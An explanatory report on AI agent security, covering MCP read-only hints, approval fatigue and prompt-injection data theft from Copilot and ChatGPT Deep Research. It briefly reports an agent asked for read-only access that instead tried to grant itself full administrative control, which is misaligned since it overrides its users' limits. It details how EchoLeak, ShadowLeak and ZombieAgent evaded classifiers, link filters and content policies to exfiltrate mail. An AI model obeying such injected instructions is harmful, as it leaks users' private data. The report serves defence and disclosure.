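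A list of permitted sites keeps the agent away from forgotten wikis and limits who can see its searches. It suits an agent that answers questions from a few known sources, such as a company's own manuals and two government websites. It removes much of the benefit of using an agent for open-ended research, since the user often does not know in advance which site has the answer. Someone also has to check how the listed sites behave. A list that included Wikidata would not have prevented the heavy traffic there. Limiting the number of requests would address that problem more directly.

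Stored copies give the most protection. The organisation downloads pages beforehand, and the agent reads the copies without contacting the original sites, so its reading cannot edit a wiki, use up a single-use link or overload a server. Wikimedia publishes downloadable copies of its databases, so agents could run many Wikidata queries without using the public service. However, stored copies go out of date and never cover the whole web. If the system fetches missing pages live, the original risks return for those pages.

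| | GET requests only | Permitted sites only | Stored copies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can opening a link change a website? | Yes, if the site ignores the convention | Yes, if a listed site ignores it | No |
| Can the agent overload a website? | Yes | Only a listed one | No, though the initial download uses some capacity |
| Who can see its searches? | Every site it contacts | The listed sites | Only whoever runs the storage |
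| What does the agent lose? | Searches and pages that need POST | All other sites | Recent changes and anything not downloaded |

Stored copies of web pages are often good enough for testing models, where OpenAI now blocks the live internet, and they make results easier to compare because every agent sees the same pages. A research agent for the public cannot rely only on stored copies, because people want today's news and prices. There also need to be rules about which pages may be stored. Google's accelerator saved copies on Google's servers, and on as many as five sites it showed people pages with other users' names on them.

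## How agent products label and approve read-only actions

When a model calls a tool, the software around it either runs the tool immediately or asks the user first. Most products ask before making changes but not before reading data. Web software can use a request's HTTP method as a rough guide to whether the request reads or changes data. Agent products need a similar way to classify tools that search a calendar, query a database or run a typed command.

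### The four hints in the Model Context Protocol

Many agent products connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program called an MCP server offers a set of tools. A calendar server, for instance, might offer one tool that lists events and another that deletes them. The agent product acts as the client. It gets the list of tools from the server, shows it to the model, and passes the model's calls to the server. A user can connect servers from several companies at once, including some that the client's developers have never examined.

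Since March 2025, the Model Context Protocol has let a server's author attach four true-or-false hints to each tool. A year later, a blog post by the protocol's maintainers described the hints and their default values.

| Hint | What "true" means | Default | What a client may do if the hint is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation |
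| destructiveHint | The tool's changes may destroy something instead of only adding to it | True | Show a warning before the call |
| idempotentHint | The client can safely repeat the same call | False | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with people or systems outside its own domain | True | Check the result for untrusted content |

The defaults are deliberately cautious, so a client should assume that a tool without hints may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with external systems. But the hints are optional, many servers have none, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

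The first three hints mainly help a client decide whether to ask the user for approval before a call. The fourth, openWorldHint, also matters after the call, because a result from outside may contain a prompt injection. A developer can truthfully set both readOnlyHint and openWorldHint to true for a web search tool. A client that checks only readOnlyHint will run the search without asking, even though the search brings in untrusted content and sends the query to someone else's server.

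### Which hints a client can trust

The protocol lets an author set readOnlyHint to true on a tool that deletes files. The client usually can't check, because the server's code may run on another company's computers. An honest author can also mislabel a tool by mistake, for example one that marks an email as read when it opens it.

The specification therefore requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, says clients should "never make tool use decisions" based on hints from untrusted servers. This rule came out of a disagreement during the maintainers' review of the original proposal. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore hints from untrusted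 servers altogether. The maintainers compromised by calling every flag a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

A client can safely act on a destructive label even from an untrusted author, because if the label is wrong, the user only sees an unnecessary prompt. A false read-only label, however, may cause the user to lose data. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent, Codex, always requires approval for a tool labelled destructive, even if it is also labelled read-only.

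The maintainers write that clients usually treat any installed server as trusted, so a server that a company built for its own staff gets the same treatment as one that an employee found on the internet.

### Declared, filtered and enforced read-only access

There are three ways to make an action read-only. The tool's author can declare in a hint that the tool changes nothing, the agent product can classify a command by its text, or the operating system or database can block changes. Suppose a manager asks an agent how many customers renewed their contracts last year, and the agent has to read the company's customer table to answer.

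With declared access, the agent calls a tool named something like "query customers", whose author has set readOnlyHint to true. The client skips the confirmation and the server runs the query. This works if the author described the tool correctly, but it fails if the tool passes on any database command the model writes and the author assumed the model would only read data, or if a later version of the tool records who last viewed each customer and nobody updates the hint. If the server's database credential permits changes, the database will carry them out. In 2025, security researchers found a way around the read-only protection in Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL, a widely used database.

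With filtered access, the product inspects each command the agent writes before running it. A simple filter might allow any query that begins with SELECT, the database command for retrieving rows. But a SELECT query can call a function stored in the database. That function may change rows, and the text of the query does not show whether it does.

Claude Code's filter for shell commands shows how much work this approach takes. Anthropic maintains a built-in list of read-only commands, including `cat`, which displays a file, and `grep`, which searches for text, but many of them have exceptions. `find` looks for files but can also delete them if the agent adds an option. Running the version-control program `git` after changing to another folder may start programs stored in that folder. On Windows, just reading a file at a network address can send the user's credentials to the computer at that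 address. Claude Code asks the user for approval in these cases, and when a command is longer than 10,000 characters or too complicated to analyse.

Even so, a filter only recognises the forms of a command that its developers anticipated. Anthropic says that a rule against a command does not match the same program invoked in a different form, and recommends a sandbox for restrictions that must hold however the command is written. In 2025, security researchers also found that flaws in Claude Code's list of read-only commands let harmful commands run without approval.

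With enforced access, the agent or server connects to the customer database through a read-only account, which was missing in the Replit case. The database then rejects any change, regardless of the tool's hint or how the command is worded. Similarly, in Codex's read-only mode, the operating system stops the commands Codex runs from writing to files, so Codex does not have to recognise every harmful command in advance.

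Enforcement depends on someone setting it up correctly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an employee who asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent instead tried to assign a role with full administrative control, and an automatic check blocked the attempt. If the role had gone through, everyone might have believed the account was read-only. Some database functions also run with their owner's permissions instead of the caller's, so even a restricted account can sometimes change data by calling one. A read-only restriction also covers only one account, so it does not help if the agent finds another credential with wider permissions.

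None of the three methods stops the agent from reading every customer's address and repeating it in an answer. But a database administrator can use the same permission system to limit what the account can see. The manager's question needs only each customer's contract date, so the administrator could hide names and addresses with little downside.

Enforced access is clearly the strongest of the three, but it also takes the most work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Access is easy to restrict on a database with one purpose but much harder on a programmer's laptop, where the agent may need hundreds of different commands, so products still rely on filters there.

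### What four coding agents run without asking

All four coding agents below can do some reading without asking the user for approval, but they differ in what requires it. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant available in Microsoft's editor VS Code or as Copilot CLI, a terminal program.

| Product and setting | Runs without asking the user | Needs approval or review |
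|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | File reads, searches and listed read-only commands | Most edits, other commands and network access |
| Codex, Auto preset | Reads, edits and commands in the project folder | Edits outside the folder and commands that need the network |
| Cursor, Auto-review | File reads and searches, pre-approved calls, and commands that can run in the sandbox | Other commands, MCP tools and web fetches, which a second model reviews |
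| Copilot in VS Code, Manual permissions | Common read-only commands | Actions that no rule, saved approval or built-in check permits |
| Copilot CLI | Searches, file reads and read-only commands | Edits, destructive commands and web addresses |

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode by default instead of Manual mode. In auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, reviews risky actions in place of the user, but file reads skip this review. The first time Claude Code uses its own reading tools to open a file outside the project folder, it asks whether to keep allowing such reads. Anthropic says the question does not appear again if the user agrees, so one approval can let every later session read most of the files on the computer.

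According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the agent can by default read files without approval, even outside the project. On 1 October 2026, Cursor added a setting that makes the agent ask before reading files outside the project, but reads inside it still need no approval. Cursor's *Agent Security* says that actions that could expose sensitive data need explicit approval, but also that reading files does not. The agent can therefore read a file of customer records inside the project without asking, though users can hide particular files from it.

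VS Code users can write a rule requiring approval for a certain command, but Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* says that in Copilot sessions the software may approve a read-only command before checking the rules. The command then runs without the user's approval. Microsoft describes automatic approval of terminal commands as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary" and recommends using a sandbox when prompt injection is a concern.

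The products differ most in how they handle web access. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* groups opening a web address with editing files and running destructive commands, all of which need the user's approval in Copilot CLI. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, allows read-only web requests by default. GitHub's choice seems better supported after the German wiki incident, but it interrupts anyone whose agent needs to look things up. Codex avoids much of this problem by searching stored copies of web pages that OpenAI maintains, and it blocks commands from using the network unless the user allows it.

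An older kind of session in VS Code, which Microsoft will remove in February 2027, splits web access into two approvals. The user first approves contacting the site, a check that prevents the agent from sending data to an untrusted one, and then approves the page's content before it reaches the model, which helps keep out prompt injections. Separate approvals match the risks of reading a page much better than a single approval to "read" it, but they can double the number of approval requests.

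### The case for auto-approval

Auto-approval means the product runs an action without asking the user. Its defenders argue that people soon stop reading frequent prompts, which is known as approval fatigue. If an agent has to ask before opening each of forty files to find a bug, the user will get used to clicking "yes", and the next prompt may be for a command that deletes something.

Anthropic's figures support this argument. Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts according to its first account of auto mode, and 97% by August 2026. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge.

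More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Once in each session, the software replaced a permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

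The experiment probably understates how careful people are with their own work, because the testers had no project at stake. Anthropic also published it while making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Still, the gap is far too large for these objections to explain fully. More importantly, the experiment did not test prompts for reading, because Claude Code already runs reads without asking. The decline within sessions suggests that adding such prompts would make people worse at spotting dangerous writes. Removing unnecessary prompts would not make them good at it, since testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

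Too many prompts also lead people to switch off protection. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Most of those rules allowed a programming language such as Python to run anything, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. If a product asked about every file, more people would probably use these settings and lose protection against deletions as well.

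So it makes sense to approve ordinary reads automatically, but that doesn't mean the agent should be able to read everything. A product can ask once about a boundary, such as the project folder, and then only when the agent tries to cross it. Cursor's new setting works this way. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, which describes a second agent that can review Codex's requests in place of the user, similarly advises users to adjust the sandbox's limits first if too many ordinary actions need review.

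Automatic reviewers do not remove the need for such a boundary. Codex's reviewer checks only actions that need approval, so it skips reads that the sandbox already permits. Claude Code's classifier also skips file reads, although a separate check scans what the agent has read for hidden instructions. Both products are more likely to catch data theft when the agent tries to send the data out than when it reads the data, but they make mistakes there too. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases where an agent went beyond what its user wanted.

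### Read-only mode in GitHub's MCP server

GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, runs an MCP server that lets agents read projects, open bug reports and propose changes. The MCP maintainers say about 17% of users turn on its read-only mode. Sam Morrow of GitHub gave the same figure at a conference in 2026, and one of his slides read "everyone used the default settings" (AI Engineer, 2026).

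That slide makes the 17% hard to interpret. Users have to edit a short configuration file to change the server's settings, and most never do. Some of the other 83% need an agent that can propose changes, but many may never have considered read-only mode. If GitHub made it the default, the share would probably be much higher, but everyone who wants the agent to do more than read would have to take an extra step.

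GitHub MCP's read-only mode relies on declared labels. Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* reproduces the code that removes every tool whose readOnlyHint is not true. GitHub wrote both the labels and the code that checks them, so a user who trusts GitHub with the tools can reasonably trust the labels. Using the hint to remove tools is also safer than using it to skip an approval prompt, because neither a persuasive message nor a careless click can restore a removed tool during the task. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the server removes it, which is inconvenient but harmless.

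Read-only mode doesn't restrict whose text the agent reads. On a public project, anyone can file a bug report containing a prompt injection, and an agent in read-only mode will read it. GitHub (2025) offers a separate option called lockdown mode, which shows the agent only content from people who have permission to change the project's code. If the agent requests a single bug report from anyone else, it gets an error. Lockdown mode suits an agent that explains code to employees, but it is useless for one that sorts bug reports from the public, because it hides those reports.

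### How other tools in a session change the risk

A hint describes one tool, but an attack may need several. The MCP maintainers cite a demonstration in which security researchers combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar MCP server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer.

Suppose an attacker sends the user a calendar invitation with instructions for AI agents in its description. When the user asks what is on today, the agent calls the calendar tool, which returns the description along with the time and place. The tool's read-only label is correct, because it has changed nothing. But if the model follows the instructions, it uses another tool to run code that collects private files and sends them to the attacker.

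If the user had connected only the calendar, the same invitation could at worst have made the agent give a strange answer, as long as the answer couldn't send data out. The maintainers call the code tool the "linchpin" of the attack and add that a single injected instruction can make any agent with unrestricted shell access leak data, whether or not it uses MCP. But MCP makes it easy to combine tools from different companies, and no single author knows what else a user has connected. The maintainers therefore call the risk "a property of the session, not of any single server".

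The same applies when every tool only reads. A mailbox search and a web fetch together provide all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, and a developer could correctly label both as read-only. A client that approves each tool separately based on its label will approve every tool the attack needs.

### Proposed labels for trust and sensitivity

A client could already use openWorldHint to catch some of these combinations, such as by blocking tools that deal with the outside world once the agent has read private data. But no existing hint marks data as private. In March 2026, there were five open proposals to add new labels or closely related features. The charter of a group that now coordinates this work, published by the Model Context Protocol, refers to six.

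GitHub and OpenAI jointly wrote the proposal for trust and sensitivity labels after running into gaps while using MCP in their own products. Other proposals would mark tools whose output may be unsafe or that handle secrets. A client could use such labels to track what has happened in a session. For example, after the agent reads an email from a stranger, the client would treat the session as tainted and either block any tool that can send data out or ask the user first. In the calendar attack, the client would have blocked the code tool or asked the user before running it, because the agent had just read an outsider's text, even though the calendar tool was read-only.

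The group is also considering labels on individual results. One mailbox search may return a restaurant's newsletter and the next a letter from a doctor, so a single label for the search tool will be too strict for the first or too lax for the second. But the server would then have to classify every result correctly while it runs.

The new labels would still be hints. They would not make a model better at resisting prompt injection, and a dishonest author could omit them or set them wrongly. The maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee. One maintainer, Jonathan Hefner, also questioned an early draft of another proposal because he could not see what a client would do differently with its labels.

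Trust and sensitivity labels have a clearer use, but they could bring back approval fatigue. Almost any agent that reads email will see a stranger's text within its first few messages. If the client then asks before every web request, users will soon approve those prompts by habit too. Blocking the requests would avoid this, but then the agent could not read a user's mail and look something up on the web in the same session.

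## EchoLeak: an email assistant that leaked data through its answers

An agent that makes no web requests can still leak private mail if the program that displays its answers makes them. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security demonstrated this on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. The attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, confidential company data could be sent to the attacker's server. The researchers named the attack EchoLeak, and the flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities.

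### How Copilot answers a question

A language model has no built-in information about a particular company's projects, so Copilot looks for relevant material before it answers. Microsoft calls this step grounding and lists emails, files, chats and meetings among the sources. The general technique is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

Suppose an employee asks when a project is due. Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, Teams chats and the company's internal sites, and adds the most relevant passages to the model's context window along with the question. The model then writes an answer from this text. Many RAG systems find relevant passages by converting the question and each passage into lists of numbers, which are similar when the meanings are similar, and picking the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Microsoft has not published the details of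 Copilot's search.

Microsoft says Copilot can retrieve only what the employee has permission to open. This prevents it from showing one employee another's private files. But the employee also has permission to open an email from a stranger, so that email can enter the same context as a confidential project plan. The permission check does not depend on who wrote a text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish trusted text from untrusted text.

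### The attack, step by step

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how the researchers got past each of Microsoft's defences.

Microsoft used a classifier, a model trained to recognise prompt injections, to keep them away from Copilot. The researchers got their email past it by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioning AI. Business emails are full of instructions to their readers, so a stricter classifier would also have blocked a lot of ordinary mail.

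Next, Copilot had to retrieve the email, although the attacker could not know what the employee would ask. The researchers therefore wrote a long email with sections on many common workplace topics, such as leave and training new staff, to give the search more chances to match a question. Ravia writes that, to the researchers' knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. However, Aim Security's Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, mentions that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. If so, a defence existed at this step, but it was not on by default.

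The model then followed the email's instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and put it in a web address. Permission checks did not prevent this, because Copilot had retrieved the information for someone entitled to see it. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation makes the model use data from inside it. Willison (2025) sees no need for a new term, since prompt injection has always worked this way.

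Copilot's answer now contained the address. A Microsoft filter removed links to outside websites from answers written in Markdown, a notation that formats text with punctuation marks. But the filter did not recognise a less common way of writing Markdown links. The researchers first used this notation for a link that the employee would have to click, and then for an image, which a browser loads automatically.

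Copilot's web page also had a content security policy, a list of the places from which the browser may load content, which should have blocked the image. It allowed images from nearly 30 addresses and address patterns, mostly for Microsoft's own services, and the attacker's server was not among them. But one of the permitted Teams services would fetch any address it received. The browser requested the image from Teams, and Teams passed the request on to the attacker's server, where the private data appeared in the log.

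Copilot normally cites the emails it uses, and a citation might have alerted the employee. The researchers' email therefore included a request, supposedly for compliance reasons, never to mention the email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public accounts, that the employee would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image.

### What Copilot did and what the display did

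During the attack, Copilot only read text and wrote an answer. It changed no files and did not contact the attacker's server itself; the browser and Teams made those requests. Someone who checked Copilot's list of tools for a way to send data out would have missed this one. Whether a read-only agent can leak data also depends on the software that displays its answers.

Withholding write access still made the attack much harder. As Reddy and Gujral point out, Copilot could not send emails on its own, so the researchers also had to find flaws in the link filter and the content security policy. Microsoft could fix those flaws without making the model resistant to prompt injection.

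The restriction prevents other harms too. Microsoft (2025) describes how an attacker could send the user's colleagues links to fake login pages through an assistant that can send messages. The messages would pass the usual checks for forged senders because they would really come from the user's account. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it.

EchoLeak could take only what was in Copilot's context, such as the chat history and the documents it had retrieved. An employee who asked about parental leave would probably have exposed less than one who asked about a planned acquisition. The attacker could not choose the question, but a single email could match many questions and so leak data more than once.

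### Disclosure, repair and severity

Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft had begun repairs by April and completed them on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw therefore remained at least partly open for about four months after the report, in a product that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted by mid-2024. Microsoft and the researchers made the flaw public on 11 June.

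Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both treat it as an information disclosure flaw that an attacker can exploit without an account or any action by the victim. The employee did have to ask Copilot something, but that is ordinary use of the product.

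Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak to steal data. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that no exploitation had occurred, and the official record, reproduced by GCVE (2025), lists exploitation as "none". Microsoft was well placed to look for earlier attacks because it ran both Copilot and the Teams service that relayed the data. Customers were poorly placed to do so, since the answers looked normal and the browser contacted only a Microsoft address. The severity scores therefore measure what an attacker could have done, not known damage.

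### Reprompt, SearchLeak and later attacks

In January 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed Reprompt, an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Copilot. According to Varonis' *Reprompt*, the victim had to click a link to Microsoft's real Copilot website. The link contained text that Copilot treated as the user's own question. This text made Copilot put private details in the addresses it opened on the attacker's server, a method used earlier in ShadowLeak.

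Copilot's safeguard removed sensitive data from only the first such request. The researchers told Copilot to do everything twice, and the second request went through intact. Their server then replied with further instructions, which let them keep requesting data even after the victim had closed the chat. In the demonstration, they obtained the user's name, location and details of past chats, according to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw, which did not affect the business version of Copilot.

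SearchLeak, which Varonis disclosed in June 2026, did affect businesses. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack on Copilot Enterprise Search that began with a link, like Reprompt, and ended with an image, like EchoLeak. Microsoft converted images in Copilot's answers to harmless text, but only after an answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as the model wrote it, so it requested the image before the conversion. The content security policy permitted images from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which can fetch a picture from any address to search for similar ones. Bing therefore relayed the data to the attacker's server, as Teams had in EchoLeak.

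With one click, an attacker could have obtained the contents of files or the subject line of an email, which often contains a login code. Microsoft rated the flaw critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10, and the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in early June, before the disclosure on 15 June, as Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* reports.

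Two more disclosures followed the same year. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another one-click attack on Copilot Personal, which Microsoft took about eight months to fix. On 3 December, the team behind EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, published three new attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that required no click. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the attacks could send data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, and code. The researchers know of no criminal use of CoSnitch or ReLeak.

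| Attack | Copilot version | What the victim did | How the data left | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 | Asked an ordinary question | Image, through Teams | May 2025 |
| Reprompt | Personal | Clicked a link | Copilot's web requests | By January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Enterprise Search | Clicked a link | Image, through Bing | June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Personal | Clicked a link | Copilot's web requests | August 2026 |
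| ReLeak | Microsoft 365 | Asked an ordinary question | Image, saved file or code | September to November 2026 |

### Repairing one route at a time

Microsoft says it responds to a reported flaw by protecting against the whole class, including variants. The later attacks suggest that it did not fully succeed. EchoLeak had shown that an attacker can use any permitted service that fetches addresses on request. Bing was already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025, yet SearchLeak could still use it a year later. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that one of the ReLeak attacks also sent its data through Bing. Microsoft made the first of the ReLeak repairs only in September, so the June repair evidently left another route through Bing open.

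In *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, Faisal (2026) quotes the Cato researchers' conclusion that "too little progress has been made". Cato benefits from a bleak conclusion because it sells protection for AI systems, but the repeated use of Bing supports it.

The repairs were still worth making, because each one disabled a working attack before any known criminal use, and the researchers had to find new flaws to build the next attack. SearchLeak depended on three separate flaws, and fixing any one of them would have stopped it. The number of disclosures is also weak evidence of whether Copilot is becoming more or less secure, because it depends on how many researchers are looking for flaws.

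But these repairs left the basic design in place. Copilot still combined strangers' text with private data and showed its answers in a program that could load content from elsewhere. With that design, Microsoft has to find every permitted service that can relay a request, including those that other teams built for other purposes and may change later.

### Remedies and their cost to usefulness

Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. It also advises organisations to plan for prompt injections that succeed. Reddy and Gujral rate several ways to contain such injections, but their ratings are reasoned estimates because they ran no experiments.

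One approach is to separate sources by trust. In its mildest form, the software marks text from outside the organisation and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. Microsoft's version, Spotlighting, can insert a special character between all the words of an untrusted document. The model can still use the document, so users lose little, but the defence only makes attacks less likely to succeed.

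A stricter form leaves external emails out of the context unless the user asks for them. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak would then fail "by design", but in their table they rate the measure as ineffective against the final, automatic leak. Both can be true because the measure keeps the malicious email out by default but doesn't stop a leak once a user has let that email in.

The stricter form also limits Copilot the most. To tell a salesperson whether a customer's latest request fits the company's price list, Copilot needs to use an external email and an internal document in the same answer. If it could use only one kind of source at a time, the salesperson would have to make the comparison. This restriction may be acceptable to a legal department that mostly searches its own files, but it would remove much of the reason for giving Copilot to a sales team.

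Filtering the output is less of a burden. The software can remove links and images that point to unapproved sites, and scan answers for passwords or personal data, although scanners are better at recognising a card number than a sentence about a secret merger. EchoLeak got past an output filter by using an unfamiliar notation, and SearchLeak got past one that acted too late. A better filter would permit only a few simple kinds of formatting instead of trying to recognise every dangerous one. It would also check each part of an answer before the browser displays it, so users might wait slightly longer for text to appear.

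Restricting what the display may load is probably the most worthwhile defence for a mail assistant. Reddy and Gujral rate a strict content security policy as effective against automatic image loading, relays through permitted services, and the resulting leak. The policy is deterministic and works whatever the model has written, provided that no permitted service will fetch an arbitrary address. The simplest version blocks all remote images. Answers would lose some pictures and icons, but few questions about email need them. Blocking remote images would have stopped the forms of EchoLeak and SearchLeak that needed no click on the answer, but not Reprompt, in which Copilot made the requests itself, or the ReLeak routes that used a saved file or code.

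Organisations can also limit what Copilot reads by attaching Microsoft's sensitivity labels to documents and stopping Copilot from summarising files with certain labels. Copilot cannot leak the contents of a document it never retrieves, whichever outbound channel an attacker finds. But someone has to label the documents correctly, and employees lose Copilot's help with contracts, salary reviews and other confidential work.

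## ShadowLeak: a research agent that leaked data by opening web addresses

In ShadowLeak, which the security company Radware demonstrated in 2025, ChatGPT's Deep Research agent sent out private data itself by opening a web address, whereas EchoLeak relied on a browser to load an image from Copilot's answer. OpenAI fixed the ShadowLeak flaw, but within two months Radware had found a way around the fix.

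### How one email made the agent leak data

OpenAI launched Deep Research in February 2025. The user names a topic, and the agent spends five to 30 minutes searching and reading before it writes a report with links to its sources. Users can connect it to Gmail and other services, so one report can draw on both private mail and the web. With access to both, the agent has all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

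Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a demonstration with two emails in one inbox. One was an ordinary personnel message containing an employee's name and home address. The other, from the attacker, appeared to be about a company restructuring but contained instructions to find the employee's details and add them to a web address that supposedly belonged to a compliance system. An attacker can hide such instructions from human readers with tiny or white text. When the user asked the agent to research that day's emails about a new employee, it read both messages and opened the address, which sent the details to the attacker's server. The user did not have to open the malicious email or click on anything.

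The agent refused a plain instruction to send personal details to an unknown address, and refused again when the researchers presented this as the user's own request. Once, it searched the web for the suspicious address instead of opening it. The researchers learned which tool opened pages by asking the agent about its capabilities and reading the parts of its reasoning that ChatGPT displayed. They then told it to use that tool and to keep trying if the connection failed. This sometimes worked, but at other times the agent opened the address without the personal details. Finally, they asked it to convert the details to Base64, saying this was for security. Base64 is a standard way of rewriting data as plain characters, and anyone can reverse it.

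Radware says the final version succeeded every time in repeated tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) quotes the same email and says it worked 50% of the time. Neither company says how many tests it ran, and Radware had several versions of the email, which may explain the difference. Even the lower rate would be enough for a criminal, who can send the same email to thousands of people at almost no cost.

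Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025 and sent a more reliable version of the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling the researchers, and marked the report as resolved on 3 September. Radware (2025) announced the flaw on 18 September. According to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack*, Radware confirmed that the attack no longer worked.

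Nobody is known to have lost data. A Radware spokesperson said the company had seen no criminal use of the flaw, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. This is fairly weak evidence that no data was stolen, because neither Radware nor the customers could see which addresses Deep Research was opening.

### Why the user's network could not see the request

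When an employee opens a link on an office computer, the request normally passes through the company's network, where the company can record it, block it or scan it for confidential data. But Deep Research runs on OpenAI's servers, so it fetches the mail from Google and the web page from the attacker's site without using the company's network. The employee's computer only exchanges messages with ChatGPT, as the company expects.

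The company's usual security products therefore had nothing to inspect. In EchoLeak, the employee's browser did make a request, although it went to a Microsoft address. ShadowLeak could also send data to a wider range of addresses. ChatGPT already limited which addresses an image in an answer could come from, but Radware observed no comparable limit on the pages the agent opened.

OpenAI could still record and check these requests because its own servers made them. A company that uses such an agent depends on the provider to detect a leak, or at least to supply records of what the agent opened. Radware, which sells protection for AI agents, recommends software that continuously compares an agent's actions with what the user asked for.

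ShadowLeak needed only a tool for reading mail and another for opening web pages, so withholding write access would not have prevented it. Withholding write access does limit what else an attacker can do. With permission to send and delete mail, the agent could have forwarded the malicious email from the victim's account and then deleted the evidence.

Meta's one-way switch, under which an agent finishes browsing before it opens private data, would have stopped the theft because the agent could not have contacted the attacker's site after reading the malicious email. But the agent also could not have looked up a company or law mentioned in an email for the user.

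### Why every web request is also a message

Deep Research wrote the employee's details into the address it opened, and OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly log such addresses. An agent can also leak data through addresses it did not write.

Even if the agent's software let it open only complete addresses prepared by someone else, its choice among them would still convey information. An attacker who controls two pages could ask the agent to open one if the company plans to buy a competitor and the other if it doesn't, and would learn which is true from a single visit.

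Information theory measures such a choice in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Choosing among *N* addresses conveys up to log₂ *N* bits. A 16-digit number has 10¹⁶ possible values, so identifying one takes log₂ 10¹⁶, or about 53.15, bits. With two addresses, each request carries one bit and the agent needs 54 requests to send the number, compared with 16 requests if it has ten addresses, one for each digit.

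| Permitted addresses | Bits per request | Requests needed for a 16-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 54 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 16 |
| 36 (letters and digits) | 5.17 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.93 | 3 |

These figures assume that every request arrives and that the attacker can tell their order. If requests may arrive out of order, the attacker can prepare a separate set of ten addresses for each of the number's 16 positions, or 160 in all, and the agent still makes only 16 requests.

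Restricting addresses is still useful. An agent that can put any text in an address can send a whole paragraph in one request. With one prepared address per character, a 2,000-character email would take 2,000 requests, which a provider could easily notice or block. The restriction protects short secrets much less. A six-digit login code takes six requests, using one prepared address for each digit from 0 to 9, and a research agent may open far more pages than that for an ordinary report.

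### ZombieAgent

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to the addresses it opened. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the researchers got around this rule with a malicious email that listed a prepared address for each letter and digit. ChatGPT spelled out private data by opening these addresses one after another, which the rule allowed because ChatGPT didn't alter them. The researchers also made separate addresses for each character position to preserve the order.

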